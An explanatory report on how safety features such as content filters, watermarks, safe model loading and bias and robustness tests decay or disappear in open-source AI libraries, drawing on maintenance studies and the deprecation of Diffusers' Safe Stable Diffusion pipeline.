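# How safety features decay and disappear in maintained open-source AI software

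## What is a safety feature in an AI library, and in what ways can it be lost?

Open-source AI libraries are collections of code for loading, training, running and testing AI models, and anyone may use, modify and share the code. A safety feature is a part of that code that exists to prevent harm. For instance, an image-generation library may contain a filter that catches pornographic or violent pictures and a routine that marks each picture as machine-made. Like other code, safety features need upkeep, and they can weaken or disappear over time. Maintainers may delete them, stop testing them, or leave them out when they write replacement software. Sometimes a feature stays in the library but stops working, and users get no error message.

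### How an open-source library changes

A library's code is kept in a repository, which the glossary of GitHub, a service that hosts open-source projects, compares to a project folder that also stores every file's revision history. Outsiders propose changes, and maintainers decide which to accept and when to publish a release, the packaged version that users install. Many projects use continuous integration, which runs automated tests whenever someone commits a change. Someone who disagrees with the maintainers can make a fork, a separate copy of the repository, and develop it differently. An owner who has finished with a project can archive it, which makes it read-only.

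A dependency is software, data or a service that another program needs to work. Diffusers, a library from the company Hugging Face for generating images and audio, depends on a framework such as PyTorch for its calculations. In November 2026, its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, offered version 0.43.0 and showed that more than 14,000 GitHub repositories used the library. Diffusers is upstream of these projects, which are called downstream. Its maintainers' decisions about a filter can therefore affect people who have never heard of Diffusers.

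Version numbers are supposed to show downstream projects what kind of change a release contains. Under Semantic Versioning, a widely used convention, the first (major) number goes up when a release breaks compatibility, the second (minor) when it adds something compatible, and the third (patch) when it only fixes bugs. In the convention's own example, a library named Firetruck depends on a package named Ladder and accepts any version from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0. Firetruck can then use Ladder 3.2.0 without being edited, but not 4.0.0 until someone has reviewed it. The convention also says that before a major release removes a feature, at least one minor release should mark it as deprecated, a public notice that the feature is discouraged and may lose support or be removed.

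This scheme has two gaps for safety features. First, anything may change at any time while the version number starts with zero, and Diffusers is still at 0.43. Second, the numbers describe only the public interface, meaning the functions and options that other programs call. If a library changes its dependencies but its interface stays the same, the new release counts as compatible, even if it dropped a package that a filter relied on.

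The other record of change is the changelog, a curated list of the notable differences between versions. Keep a Changelog, a popular guide to writing one, sorts entries under six headings: Added, Changed, Deprecated, Removed, Fixed and Security. Security is for vulnerabilities, and there is no heading for safety, so the deletion of a content filter would be listed under Removed with any unrelated removals.

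### What counts as a safety feature

A safety feature is a part of a library meant to prevent, limit, detect or measure harm from an AI system. If a whole package is meant to do this, it is a safety tool.

The most familiar safety feature is the output filter, which checks what a model has produced before the user sees it. Pipelines for the image generator Stable Diffusion (a pipeline is a ready-made sequence of steps from prompt to picture) could include a filter called the "safety checker". Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* page describes it as a module that estimates whether images "could be considered offensive or harmful". Another safety feature is the watermark, a signal hidden in the picture itself. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* recommends adding one so that downstream applications can recognise a machine-made image.

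A moderation step passes a user's request, or the model's reply, to a separate classifier. Meta's Llama Guard is a model built for this job, and the catalogue *awesome-safety-tools* lists it alongside IBM's Granite Guardian and the Guardrails AI framework. Safe file loading prevents a downloaded model file from running hidden code. Bias tests measure how a model treats different groups of people, and robustness tests measure how it behaves when its inputs change, but these tests don't block anything. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined tools including CleverHans, which lets developers test a model with inputs altered on purpose to mislead it.

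Hugging Face uses "safety feature" more broadly. Its *Ethical guidelines for developing the Diffusers library* (2023) includes in its list of safety features and mechanisms a discussion tab on the company's website, a "Not For All Eyes" tag and licences that restrict how people may use a model. These may well reduce harm, but they fall outside the narrower definition because they are not parts of the library and no release of it can delete or break them.

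### Safety and security

Filters and watermarks look like safety, and protection against malicious files looks like security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the two by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resisting deliberate attack. In their example of a message sent over a noisy line, a checksum, which is a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but an adversary who alters the message can compute a new checksum. The sender needs a code that depends on a secret key to catch the adversary. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, separate the two by what each protects. Safety work addresses the consequences when an AI system fails, while security work protects particular components of the system.

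Safe file loading is a matter of both safety and security, whichever way the two are distinguished. PyTorch used to load models by default with pickle, a Python module that can import and run any function named in the file it opens. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki gave the example of an intern at ByteDance who attacked the company's model training by planting code in checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. A deliberate attack like this is a security matter. But hidden code that runs when a program opens a model could also switch off every filter in that program, and Qi and colleagues point out that security is often a precondition for safety. PyTorch's own announcements use both words for its remedy, a restricted loading mode. In the developer post, mikaylagawarecki expected it to improve "the safety of torch.load", the function that opens model files,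 while the PyTorch 2.6 announcement presented it as a security improvement.

Whether a defect is called a vulnerability affects how it is reported. A vulnerability gets its own heading in the changelog and often an identifier in a public database, while a content filter that begins to miss violent images gets no heading or identifier. Security software can use these identifiers to check the packages a company has installed for known vulnerabilities.

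### Five conditions and the losses that break them

A safety feature can be present in a repository without protecting anyone. It is working if it meets the five conditions below, and each kind of loss violates a different one. The last column applies Keep a Changelog's rules to each case.

| Condition | Loss that breaks it | Where a changelog would record it |
|---|---|---|
| It is present in the current release | Removal | Under Removed, after an earlier notice under Deprecated |
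| It is on by default, or easy to find | Change of default | Under Changed |
| It actually runs | Silent no-op | Nowhere, until someone finds the fault |
| Someone tests it | End of testing | Under Deprecated if the maintainers announce it, otherwise nowhere |
| It works against current models and threats | Obsolescence | Nowhere, because the code has not changed |

Removal is the easiest kind of loss to notice and in one respect the mildest. Under Semantic Versioning, maintainers must not change a version after releasing it, so users who stay on the old release keep the filter, along with that release's unfixed bugs.

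PyTorch's restricted loading mode shows how much a default can matter. Before version 2.6, programmers had to turn the mode on by setting an option named weights_only. Since 2.6, it has been on unless they turn it off. Reversing that change would leave the protective code intact but remove the protection from everyone who had never set the option. For features that nobody expects to be on all the time, such as a bias test, the equivalent loss happens when the manual stops mentioning them.

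A silent no-op is a feature that appears to be on but does nothing and raises no error. The watermark in the pipeline for Stable Diffusion XL, a later version of the image generator, comes close to this. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL* page, the pipeline adds a watermark by default if the user has installed a separate package, and otherwise adds none.

End of testing is different because the feature may still work when the tests stop. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* page now carries a notice that users may keep using the pipeline, but that the company will not test it or accept changes to it. The feature is not yet lost, but there are no longer tests to show when it breaks, so it is better to treat the end of testing as decay, a stage on the way to loss.

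A safety feature can become obsolete when the library stays the same while its surroundings change. Owotogbe and colleagues describe two such changes that affect robustness tools. The frameworks they depend on release new versions, and researchers keep publishing new attacks, so an outdated evaluation may give a false sense of security. New attacks also threaten safe loading. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes a flaw that let a crafted file corrupt memory, and possibly run code, even with the restricted mode switched on. Version 2.10.0 fixed the flaw.

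A safety feature can also be lost without anyone deleting or changing it, when users are expected to move to a newer pipeline, library or server that may never have had it. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* confirms that the Stable Diffusion XL pipeline lacks the checker of earlier versions. The old pipeline's checker can still meet all five conditions while the people it protected move elsewhere. This omission differs from a removal, even though the first condition fails in the software that people now use, because it leaves no trace in the revision history or changelog. A removal leaves a deleted line in the history and possibly a changelog entry, but someone has to compare the two pieces of software to notice an omission.

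### Switching a filter off, and retraining a model

These losses differ from a user turning a feature off, because then the feature remains in place for everyone else and the user knows it is off. For example, the PyTorch post tells programmers to set weights_only to False if they need to open certain older kinds of file, and the Diffusers documentation shows how to disable the watermark. The distinction is less clear when a downstream project disables a feature for all of its users, most of whom will never read the line of code that does it. For them the default has changed, so the downstream project has lost the feature.

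Retraining a model to remove its refusals is less closely related to the loss of a library's safety features. Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests, and someone with a copy of such a model can train it further until it no longer refuses. The refusal behavior is in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and not in the library that runs the model, so the library's maintainers cannot lose or restore it in a release. Retraining to remove refusals is also always deliberate, whereas a library can lose a filter without anyone intending it.

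### Two hard cases

Some software stops receiving commits because it is finished. Owotogbe and colleagues count a repository as inactive if its main branch received no commits in the 180 days before 21 January 2026, and CleverHans is inactive by that rule. They also say that a repository without recent commits may still work stably and give reproducible results. Inactivity alone therefore doesn't show whether a repository's safety features have been lost.

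The testing condition is hard to apply to finished tools, because continuous integration starts when somebody commits a change. A repository that receives no commits runs no such tests, even as the frameworks it depends on change. The condition therefore has to mean that someone runs the feature against current versions, perhaps on a schedule or in a downstream project's own tests, and not that the code itself keeps changing. Whether a finished tool also meets the last condition depends on how fast the threat it addresses changes, which the date of its last commit doesn't show. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), written by the format's developers, describes a safetensors file as a short header followed by raw numbers, with no means of executing anything. Such a format could probably stay unchanged for years and protect its users just as well. A collection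 of attacks for testing image classifiers, however, falls behind each time someone publishes a better attack.

The other hard case is a weak filter that maintainers withdraw because a better one exists. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski et al., 2023) did not use Stable Diffusion's built-in checker to count inappropriate images in its experiments, because the checker flagged too many harmless ones. If maintainers replaced a checker like that with a more accurate one, this would count as a removal under a literal reading of the table, even though users would be better off. It makes more sense to count protection against a particular harm than to count pieces of code. The replacement then has to meet the same five conditions for the same users. A better classifier in a separate package does not meet them, because users must first hear about it and then install it.

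If the maintainers remove the weak filter without replacing it, that is a loss by this definition, but it may still be defensible. Users have a reason to switch off a filter that blocks many harmless pictures, and some will have done so long before the maintainers removed it.

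## How many open-source safety tools are still maintained?

Two studies of open-source safety tools found that most of the tools they covered had seen no recent development. In one, five of the 28 tools for testing a model's robustness were active in January 2026. In the other, about a third of the tools for measuring or reducing bias were active when the study classified them. No similar count appears to exist for filters, watermarks or moderation classifiers.

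The shares depend heavily on how long a repository can go without a commit before it counts as inactive. They also don't track individual features, which can disappear from a library that developers are actively working on.

### Robustness tools

Owotogbe and colleagues began with 11 tools that an earlier review had compared. They then searched GitHub for 43 terms, including the names of known tools, and took up to ten results from each search, which gave them 334 more candidates. They excluded tutorials, loose attack scripts and code that only reproduced a single paper, then added the remaining 17 tools to the original 11.

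Under the 180-day rule, five of the 28 tools were active (17.9%), 22 were inactive (78.6%) and one was archived (3.6%). The archived tool was PromptBench, Microsoft's library for testing language models. Only one of the 11 tools in the earlier review was still active, although that review was published in 2025 to help people choose a tool.

The 180-day cut-off is strict, and a looser one would raise the share of tools counted as active. Six of the inactive tools had received a commit in 2025, but too early in the year to meet the cut-off. A one-year cut-off would have made up to 11 of the 28 tools active, or 39%. Another 12 tools had received their last commit in 2023 or earlier and would probably be inactive under any reasonable rule.

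A tool's popularity is a poor guide to whether developers still maintain it. The table lists the five tools with the most GitHub stars (bookmarks that users give to projects they like), then the four remaining active tools.

| Tool | Stars | Last commit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 6,402 | 2023 | Inactive |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 5,784 | 2025 | Active |
| TextAttack | 3,348 | 2025 | Inactive |
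| Foolbox | 2,936 | 2024 | Inactive |
| PromptBench | 2,771 | 2024 | Archived |
| SecML Malware | 242 | 2025 | Active |
| SecML-Torch | 102 | 2025 | Active |
| LLMart | 44 | 2025 | Active |
| ASTRA-RL | 25 | 2025 | Active |

CleverHans has more stars than any other tool in the study, and 108 people have contributed code to it. It received 119 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 2019 but only 25 in 2021, and its last commit came in 2023. Users still gave it 221 more stars in 2025. A star total mostly reflects past interest, because stars remain after development stops. Someone choosing a robustness tool by stars would probably start with CleverHans, and would then have to check whether it still runs with current versions of PyTorch or TensorFlow.

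### What separates active tools from inactive ones

Owotogbe and colleagues compared the five active tools with the 22 inactive ones on 12 measures, such as the number of commits and contributors, mostly covering the previous 24 months. For each measure, they used a Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the repositories and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. Nine of the 12 differed significantly between the groups (p ≤ 0.05).

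Running 12 tests makes false alarms likely. If none of the measures really differed and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass the threshold 46% of the time. The Holm correction deals with this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and demanding more of the small ones. The smallest must be no more than 0.05/12, the next no more than 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. Six measures passed:

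- merged pull requests (p = 0.0005)
- closed pull requests (p = 0.0012)
- number of contributors (p = 0.0021)
- closed issues, meaning bug reports and requests that someone has dealt with (p = 0.0022)
- total commits (p = 0.0045)
- commits by the most active developer (p = 0.0067)

The seventh, total issues, was dropped because its p-value of 0.0184 was above the threshold of 0.0083. The number of open pull requests and the longest gap between commits were also dropped.

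Owotogbe and colleagues define an active tool as one with a recent commit, so active tools were bound to have more commits, but the size of the gap is still informative. The median active tool had 144 commits and seven contributors over the 24 months, while the median inactive tool had no commits or contributors. The researchers treat the comparison as exploratory because only five tools were active, and they warn that the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, by far the busiest project, raises several of the averages.

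How long maintainers took to resolve issues did not separate the groups. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox averaged 173 days across 903 closed issues, while CleverHans averaged 80 days. Slow resolution is therefore weak evidence that a project is being abandoned, since it may only mean that many people use the tool and report problems.

Much of the recorded work involved keeping the tools compatible with other software. A keyword search of issues and pull requests found 320 that mentioned an API (a library's public interface) and 104 that mentioned deprecation. Half of the closed API items were closed in less than five days, but a few took much longer, which raised the mean to 54 days. A robustness tool needs upkeep even when nobody wants new features, because the surrounding frameworks keep changing.

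### How long a tool stays active

A count of active tools on a single date can mix tools that have lasted nine years with tools that started last spring. To estimate how long tools last, a study has to account for those still active, whose end dates are unknown. Leaving them out or treating today as their end date would make tools look shorter-lived than they are.

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to study patient survival, includes tools that are still active when observation ends in the calculation up to their last observed age, then drops them. Suppose a study follows five tools. Three become inactive, at ages one, two and four years. The other two are still active when observation ends, at ages three and five. Each time a tool becomes inactive, the method multiplies the running survival estimate by the share of tools still under observation at that age that stayed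 active.

| Age | Tools under observation | What happens | Estimated share still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 | One becomes inactive | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 2 years | 4 | One becomes inactive | 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 |
| 3 years | 3 | Observation of one ends | 0.6 |
| 4 years | 2 | One becomes inactive | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 |
| 5 years | 1 | Observation of one ends | 0.3 |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate at age *t* is the product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every age up to *t* at which a tool became inactive, where *d* is the number that became inactive at that age and *n* is the number still under observation just before. The median survival time is the first age at which the estimate falls to 0.5 or below, which is four years here. The simple share of tools still active is two in five, or 0.4, which is higher than the Kaplan-Meier estimate because it counts the three-year-old tool as a survivor, although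 that tool has not yet completed its fourth year.

The example also shows how fragile the later estimates are. A single tool halved the estimate at year four, because only two were left.

Owotogbe and colleagues applied the method to their 27 tools that were not archived, counting a tool as inactive once it had gone 180 days without a commit. They estimated that 92.44% of tools remain active after one year and 30.42% after five, and that the median time a tool stays active is 40.63 months (about 3.4 years).

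The paper also contains a second, conflicting set of estimates, with 85.7% of tools still active after one year, 46.8% after three and 25.5% after five, and a median of 2.89 years. The two medians differ by half a year, almost exactly the 180 days that the method adds after the last commit, so the second set probably treats the last commit as the end of a tool's active life. The paper's abstract and conclusion rely on the first set, but the practical difference is small, since in both sets about half of the tools stop within three years or a little more.

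Both sets of estimates are uncertain because the sample is small. Owotogbe and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals that widen as the tools age, and they advise caution beyond about five years. By a rough calculation, an estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points even if they had followed all 27 tools for five full years. Three of the five active tools were younger than that, so the real margin is wider.

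### Fairness tools

Much of the robustness study's design comes from the earlier fairness study. For that study, *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for tools similar to well-known ones such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft. They classified 32.2% of the tools as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived.

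The fairness study classified tools with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, rather than with a simple commit rule. It trained the classifier on 1,003 repositories, using labels from *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* (2020), by Jailton Coelho and colleagues. The projects labelled inactive were typically ones whose maintainers had declared that they no longer looked after them. The classifier then compared each fairness tool with the labelled repositories on 12 measures of activity over two years, the same measures the robustness study later used.

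The number of tools in the study is unclear. The abstract gives 50, the introduction and conclusion give 61, and the findings give 62. None of these fits the published percentages, which match 19 active, 37 inactive and three archived tools, or 59 in total. The significance tests used 20 active and 36 inactive tools, which also makes 59 with the archived ones but counts one more tool as active and one fewer as inactive. These inconsistencies hardly change the overall shares. In June 2025, Mim presented a revised version, *An Investigation into Open-Source Fairness Tool Sustainability*, at ResponsibleSE, a workshop on responsible software engineering in Trondheim.

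Mim and colleagues also report that 53% of fairness projects become inactive within their first three years. They measured each project's life from its first commit to its last and describe no adjustment for young projects that are still running. A two-year-old tool that is still active could become inactive in its third year, so 53% is probably too low. The second set of robustness estimates, which seems to date the end of a tool's life in the same way, also implies that 53% stop within three years, though such close agreement is partly luck with samples this small.

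Eight of the 12 measures differed between active and inactive fairness tools at the 0.05 level, with no correction for multiple tests. Applying the Holm correction to the published p-values leaves six significant. Five of these are also among the six that survived in the robustness study: contributors, total commits, closed issues, closed pull requests and merged pull requests. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the classifier had used the same measures to decide which tools were active, so the two groups were almost certain to differ on them.

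The fairness tools with the steadiest activity mostly came from companies and other organisations outside universities. The robustness data show the same pattern, but only weakly. In Owotogbe and colleagues' table of tools, two of the seven industry tools and three of the 20 academic ones were active. If one of those two industry tools had been inactive, the difference would have disappeared.

### Are robustness tools in worse shape than fairness tools?

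The difference between 18% active and 32% active doesn't show that robustness tools are less well maintained, because one study applied a commit rule and the other used a trained classifier. Under the commit rule, a tool with a single commit in the past 180 days is active, however quiet it was before. The classifier could label the same tool inactive because it resembles abandoned projects in other respects. It could also classify a tool as active because of busy months before the 180-day window.

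A companion paper, *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025), examined 62 fairness tools and counted a tool as active if it had received a commit within the past year. This allows a somewhat better comparison because several earlier studies of open-source software used the same threshold, as Coelho and colleagues note in *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?*

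| Tools | Test for "active" | Share active |
|---|---|---|
| 28 robustness tools | Commit in the past 180 days | 18% |
| 28 robustness tools | Commit in the past year | Up to 39% |
| 59 fairness tools | Trained classifier | 32% |
| 62 fairness tools | Commit in the past year | 32% |

Under the one-year rule, the robustness tools look no worse than the fairness tools, and perhaps slightly better. The comparison is loose because the fairness count is for 2024 and the robustness count is for January 2026. Both teams also kept only the top results for each keyword, which favoured tools that are easy to find. Obscure tools may well be in worse condition, in which case all four shares are too high. The two studies support only the conclusion that between a fifth and two-fifths of the better-known tools were under development.

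### Ordinary open-source projects

Most open-source projects do not last long, so these figures need a baseline. *An Empirical Study on the Survival Rate of GitHub Projects* (Ait, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot, 2022) followed all 1,127 repositories created in 2016 for NPM packages (JavaScript), R packages (statistics), WordPress plugins and Laravel packages (web development). Many died in their first year, and the chance of surviving for more than five years was below 50%.

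The five-year estimate for robustness tools, 30%, is also below 50%, so the two results are compatible. They do not show that robustness tools do worse, because web plugins are very different from Python research code, and the projects in the 2016 group all started in the same year, while the robustness tools came out between 2016 and 2025. Ait and colleagues also found that projects typically alternate between bursts of intensive coding and long quiet periods, so a 180-day rule can label a project inactive when it is only between bursts.

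Research software may be a closer match, because most of the robustness tools came from universities. *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) applied a six-month commit rule and survival analysis to projects in SciCat, a curated catalogue of scientific software. It compared groups of projects by their average survival within a 15-year window (the area under the survival curve up to that point) and found that scientific software survives better than people tend to assume. If so, an academic origin does not by itself mean a project will be abandoned. However, a curated catalogue may leave out the smallest and shortest-lived projects, which would make scientific software look more durable than it is.

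The survival analysis in *Is this GitHub Project Maintained?* can't serve as a baseline for the share of all projects that fail, because it covers only the 2,856 projects that the paper's model had already classified as unmaintained. It can show how quickly those projects failed.

Findings on ordinary projects do match those of the two safety studies on what tends to accompany survival. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier analysis with two different statistical methods. Projects with large teams, frequent revisions and major releases were more likely to survive, as were those with copies on more than one hosting service. In both safety studies, the number of contributors also separated active tools from inactive ones. These findings don't establish that adding contributors keeps a project alive,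 since a healthy project also attracts them.

It is therefore unknown whether safety tools fare worse than other software. To find out, someone would need to match each safety tool with an ordinary machine-learning project of similar age, size and origin, and use the same rule to judge whether each is still maintained. Even if safety tools were typical, users would still have a problem, because an assessment that relies on a bias or robustness test needs that test to keep working for as long as the model is in use.

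### Features lost inside active libraries

Both safety studies count repositories, so a library with recent commits counts as active whatever happens to its safety features. Diffusers would easily pass either study's commit rule, although Hugging Face has stopped testing the library's Safe Stable Diffusion pipeline. An inactive tool, on the other hand, may still work. The share of safety features that users have lost could therefore be higher or lower than the share of inactive repositories.

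The closest thing to a count of safety features is *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, a study of projects that use fairness tools. Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched for projects that import tools such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, and found 1,096 candidates. Most were coursework, copies of research experiments or other code that was not an applied project. After filtering, only 20 repositories were building or applying a specific machine-learning model. The researchers then checked every commit in them to see when developers had added or removed a call to a fairness function.

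In the latest versions of the 20 projects, 99 of the 106 calls measured bias and only seven tried to reduce it. The measuring calls had a median lifespan of about 620 days, compared with 140 days for the calls that reduced bias. Developers rarely removed either kind. They removed two measuring functions during the study, and two bias-reducing functions less than a month after adding them. Most of the measuring calls stayed in place with little or no change.

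If nobody removed a call, Cannavale and colleagues ended its lifespan at the last commit they analysed, so a short lifespan may only mean that the project was short. They did not make a Kaplan-Meier adjustment for this. By the dates they list, 19 of the 20 projects lasted less than 620 days from first commit to last. The exception is KServe, a large platform for running models. Either KServe strongly influences the median lifespan for measuring calls, or the study counted some calls as lasting beyond the end of their projects.

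The study also does not show what happened inside the fairness tools. A project may keep calling a function that its maintainers no longer test, and the search would still count that call as alive. To count losses inside libraries, someone would have to list the safety features in one release and check each of them in every later release.

Part of that work could be automated. *Software evolution* describes a method for tracking when lines and tokens of source code are added and deleted over decades, and analyzes 3.3 billion such events. The same method could find the release in which a filter's code disappeared. It would not detect that a filter still in the code no longer runs, and it could mistake a rewritten filter for a deleted one, so a person would still have to run the feature and check the result. No one appears to have published such a count for safety features.

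## What happens when a safety feature is openly deprecated?

When maintainers announce a deprecation, they leave a record that outsiders can follow. Two safety features have such a record, Safe Stable Diffusion and ConstitutionalChain. Safe Stable Diffusion is a pipeline in Diffusers that steers images away from violence, nudity and similar content as the model generates them. ConstitutionalChain, part of the LangChain library for building applications around language models, has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers. In both cases the old code stayed available after the announcement, but much of the work of keeping the protection going passed to users.

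### How safe latent diffusion works

Safe Stable Diffusion acts during image generation, while the safety checker examines only finished images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* introduced this method, which needs no retraining or separate classifier because it uses the image model's existing representation of offensive content.

The model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of about 50 steps. At each step it predicts the noise in the picture as a long list of numbers. It does this twice, once without any text and once with the user's prompt. Let *u* be one number from the prediction without text, and *p* the same number from the prediction with the prompt. The usual formula, called classifier-free guidance, combines them:

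guided prediction = *u* + *g*(*p* − *u*)

The difference *p* − *u* is the direction in which the prompt shifts the picture, and the guidance scale *g* sets how strongly.

Safe latent diffusion adds a third prediction, *s*, which the model makes from a description of unsafe content. The default description lists 20 things, from hate and harassment to weapons and cruelty, and users can edit it. The formula becomes:

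guided prediction = *u* + *g*(*p* − *u* − *γ*), where *γ* = *μ*(*s* − *u*)

Here *s* − *u* is the direction in which the unsafe description would pull the picture, and the formula subtracts it. The weight *μ* lies between 0 and 1 and differs from one number to the next:

*μ* = min(1, *k*|*p* − *s*|) if *p* − *s* < *λ*, and 0 otherwise

The threshold *λ* decides which numbers the method changes. It is meant to pick out those where the prompt is leading toward the unsafe concept, and a higher threshold picks out more of them. The safety scale *k* sets how quickly the weight reaches its limit of 1. (The paper's equation has "max" where this one has "min", but its text explains that the method clips the weight at 1, which requires "min".)

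Suppose that *u* = 0.200, *p* = 0.205 and *s* = 0.210, with the pipeline's default settings of *g* = 7.5, *k* = 1,000 and *λ* = 0.01. Ordinary guidance gives 0.200 + 7.5 × 0.005 = 0.2375, so the prompt raises the number, as the unsafe description would. The safety term applies because *p* − *s* is −0.005, which is below the threshold *λ*. The method clips *k*|*p* − *s*| from 5 to 1. The result is 0.200 + 7.5 × (0.005 − 0.010) = 0.1625, so the number falls instead. If *p* had been 0.230, *p* − *s* would have been 0.020, above the threshold, and the method would have made no safety adjustment.

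Two more settings control the timing. During a warm-up period, the method computes the safety term but doesn't apply it, so the composition of the picture can form first. A longer warm-up leaves the final picture closer to what the user would have got anyway. Momentum then strengthens the correction wherever it keeps pointing the same way:

*γ*(*t*) = *μ*(*s* − *u*) + *m* × *ν*(*t*)

*ν*(*t* + 1) = *b* × *ν*(*t*) + (1 − *b*) × *γ*(*t*)

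The running average *ν* starts at zero and builds up even during the warm-up. The setting *b* controls how much of the old average is kept, and *m* controls how much of the average goes into the correction *γ*. If *μ*(*s* − *u*) stayed constant, *γ* would approach 1/(1 − *m*) times that value, which is about 1.43 times at the default *m* of 0.3 and 2 times at an *m* of 0.5.

### How much it reduced harmful images

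The researchers built a test set called I2P, for "inappropriate image prompts". They searched Lexica, a collection of Stable Diffusion images, for 26 keywords in seven categories such as violence, self-harm and sexual content, and took the prompts that real users had written. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. An automated tool rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, so a filter that blocked bad words would have missed nearly all of them.

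They generated ten images for each prompt and ran two classifiers on each image. Q16 detects many kinds of inappropriate content, while NudeNet was set to detect only exposed genitals. An image counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone, for the four ready-made settings of safe latent diffusion, and for a simpler alternative called a negative prompt, which replaces *u* in the ordinary formula with the prediction for the unsafe description.

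| Method | Warm-up steps | Safety scale *k* | Threshold *λ* | Momentum *m* | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion alone | – | – | – | – | 39% |
| Negative prompt | – | – | – | – | 18% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% |

The strongest setting cut the share of flagged images by about three-quarters. The real reduction may be larger, because Q16 also flags harmless pictures. The researchers estimated its false alarm rate at roughly 9%, about the same as the share of images still flagged. The method also reduced a bias in the model. When the prompt was a nationality followed by the word "body", Stable Diffusion produced nudity in more than 75% of images for Japan, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. The strong setting lowered these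 figures to 12% for Japan and about 9% on average.

How much the method harms image quality is less clear. A standard measure of fidelity worsened from 14.43 without the method to 18.76 at the maximum setting (lower is better). In a user study, participants rated the safer image as equal to or better than the original in 62% to 64% of judgements. The paper concludes that users slightly preferred the safer images, but this doesn't follow, because the figure includes ties. If ties were common, users may have preferred the original more often than the safer image.

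Diffusers uses the medium setting by default, and at 19% it did no better than a negative prompt at 18%. Only the strong and maximum settings clearly beat the negative prompt. A negative prompt does change the picture more, and users can't then use it for anything else. Still, someone who lost access to Safe Stable Diffusion could get about the same protection as its default setting if they knew to type the list of unsafe things into an ordinary pipeline as a negative prompt every time.

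### From ethical guidelines to deprecation

Safe Stable Diffusion reached Diffusers in late 2022, and Hugging Face already explained its settings in the version 0.8.0 documentation by referring to the paper's equations. The feature was never on by default, so programmers had to choose it over the ordinary pipeline.

Hugging Face's ethical guidelines for the Diffusers library, announced on 2 March 2023, named this pipeline as an example of "encouraging safety in deployment". *Diffusers' Ethical Guidelines*, the version that went into the library's documentation, commits the maintainers to explaining their choices to users, giving users a consistent level of attention, and keeping the project's goals "lean and coherent". The guidelines apply mainly to technical choices that raise ethically sensitive issues. Deprecating one of the document's own examples of a safety mechanism would seem to be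 such a choice. The commitment to a lean project favors having fewer pipelines, but the commitment to transparency calls for the maintainers to explain why they dropped this one.

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of diffusers*, which reproduces the library's release notes, lists the next two relevant changes, made in mid-2025 in version 0.34.0. In the first (#11458), a contributor named yao-matrix made the pipeline's tests pass on Intel's graphics processors and on Nvidia's A100. This shows that the tests existed and that someone outside the safety field was willing to repair them. It doesn't show any special interest in safety, because yao-matrix was doing the same for dozens of other tests. The second (#11596) introduced shared code "to simplify pipeline deprecation process", so that maintainers no longer had to handle each deprecation separately.

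In version 0.35.0, released about two months later, the maintainers updated the documentation on deprecated pipelines (#11838), deprecated the BLIP ControlNet pipeline (#11877), and removed the tests for deprecated pipelines in two batches (#11879 and #11895). The titles of these changes don't identify every pipeline affected, so it isn't clear exactly when Safe Stable Diffusion was deprecated. A later documentation change, in version 0.38.0, is also titled "deprecate pipelines", according to Hugging Face's *Releases*.

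Few users would have noticed any of this in the 0.35.0 release notes. The introduction covers new image and video pipelines, faster loading and new training scripts. The removal of the tests appears only in the full list of changes, which has well over a hundred entries, and nothing there connects it with safety. Users could learn of the deprecation only by opening the pipeline's own page or knowing which entries to look for.

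### What users of the pipeline have left

The deprecation notice on Hugging Face's page for the Safe Stable Diffusion pipeline gives no reason and no removal date. The maintainers have been more specific about other features. When they deprecated the DDUF file format in version 0.40.0, they announced that they would remove the option for loading it in 0.41.0, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026). That gave DDUF users a deadline for finding an alternative, while users of Safe Stable Diffusion know only that the pipeline worked when the maintainers last tested it.

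The refusal to accept changes may matter more than the end of testing. Maintainers often deprecate a feature because they have no time for it, but still accept repairs from volunteers. Here they have ruled that out, so they would now refuse a fix like yao-matrix's. Anyone who wants to repair the pipeline has to copy it into another project. One copy already exists in a version of Diffusers for the MindSpore framework, and MindSpore Lab's *stable diffusion safe* documents how to use it. PyTorch users would have to switch frameworks to benefit.

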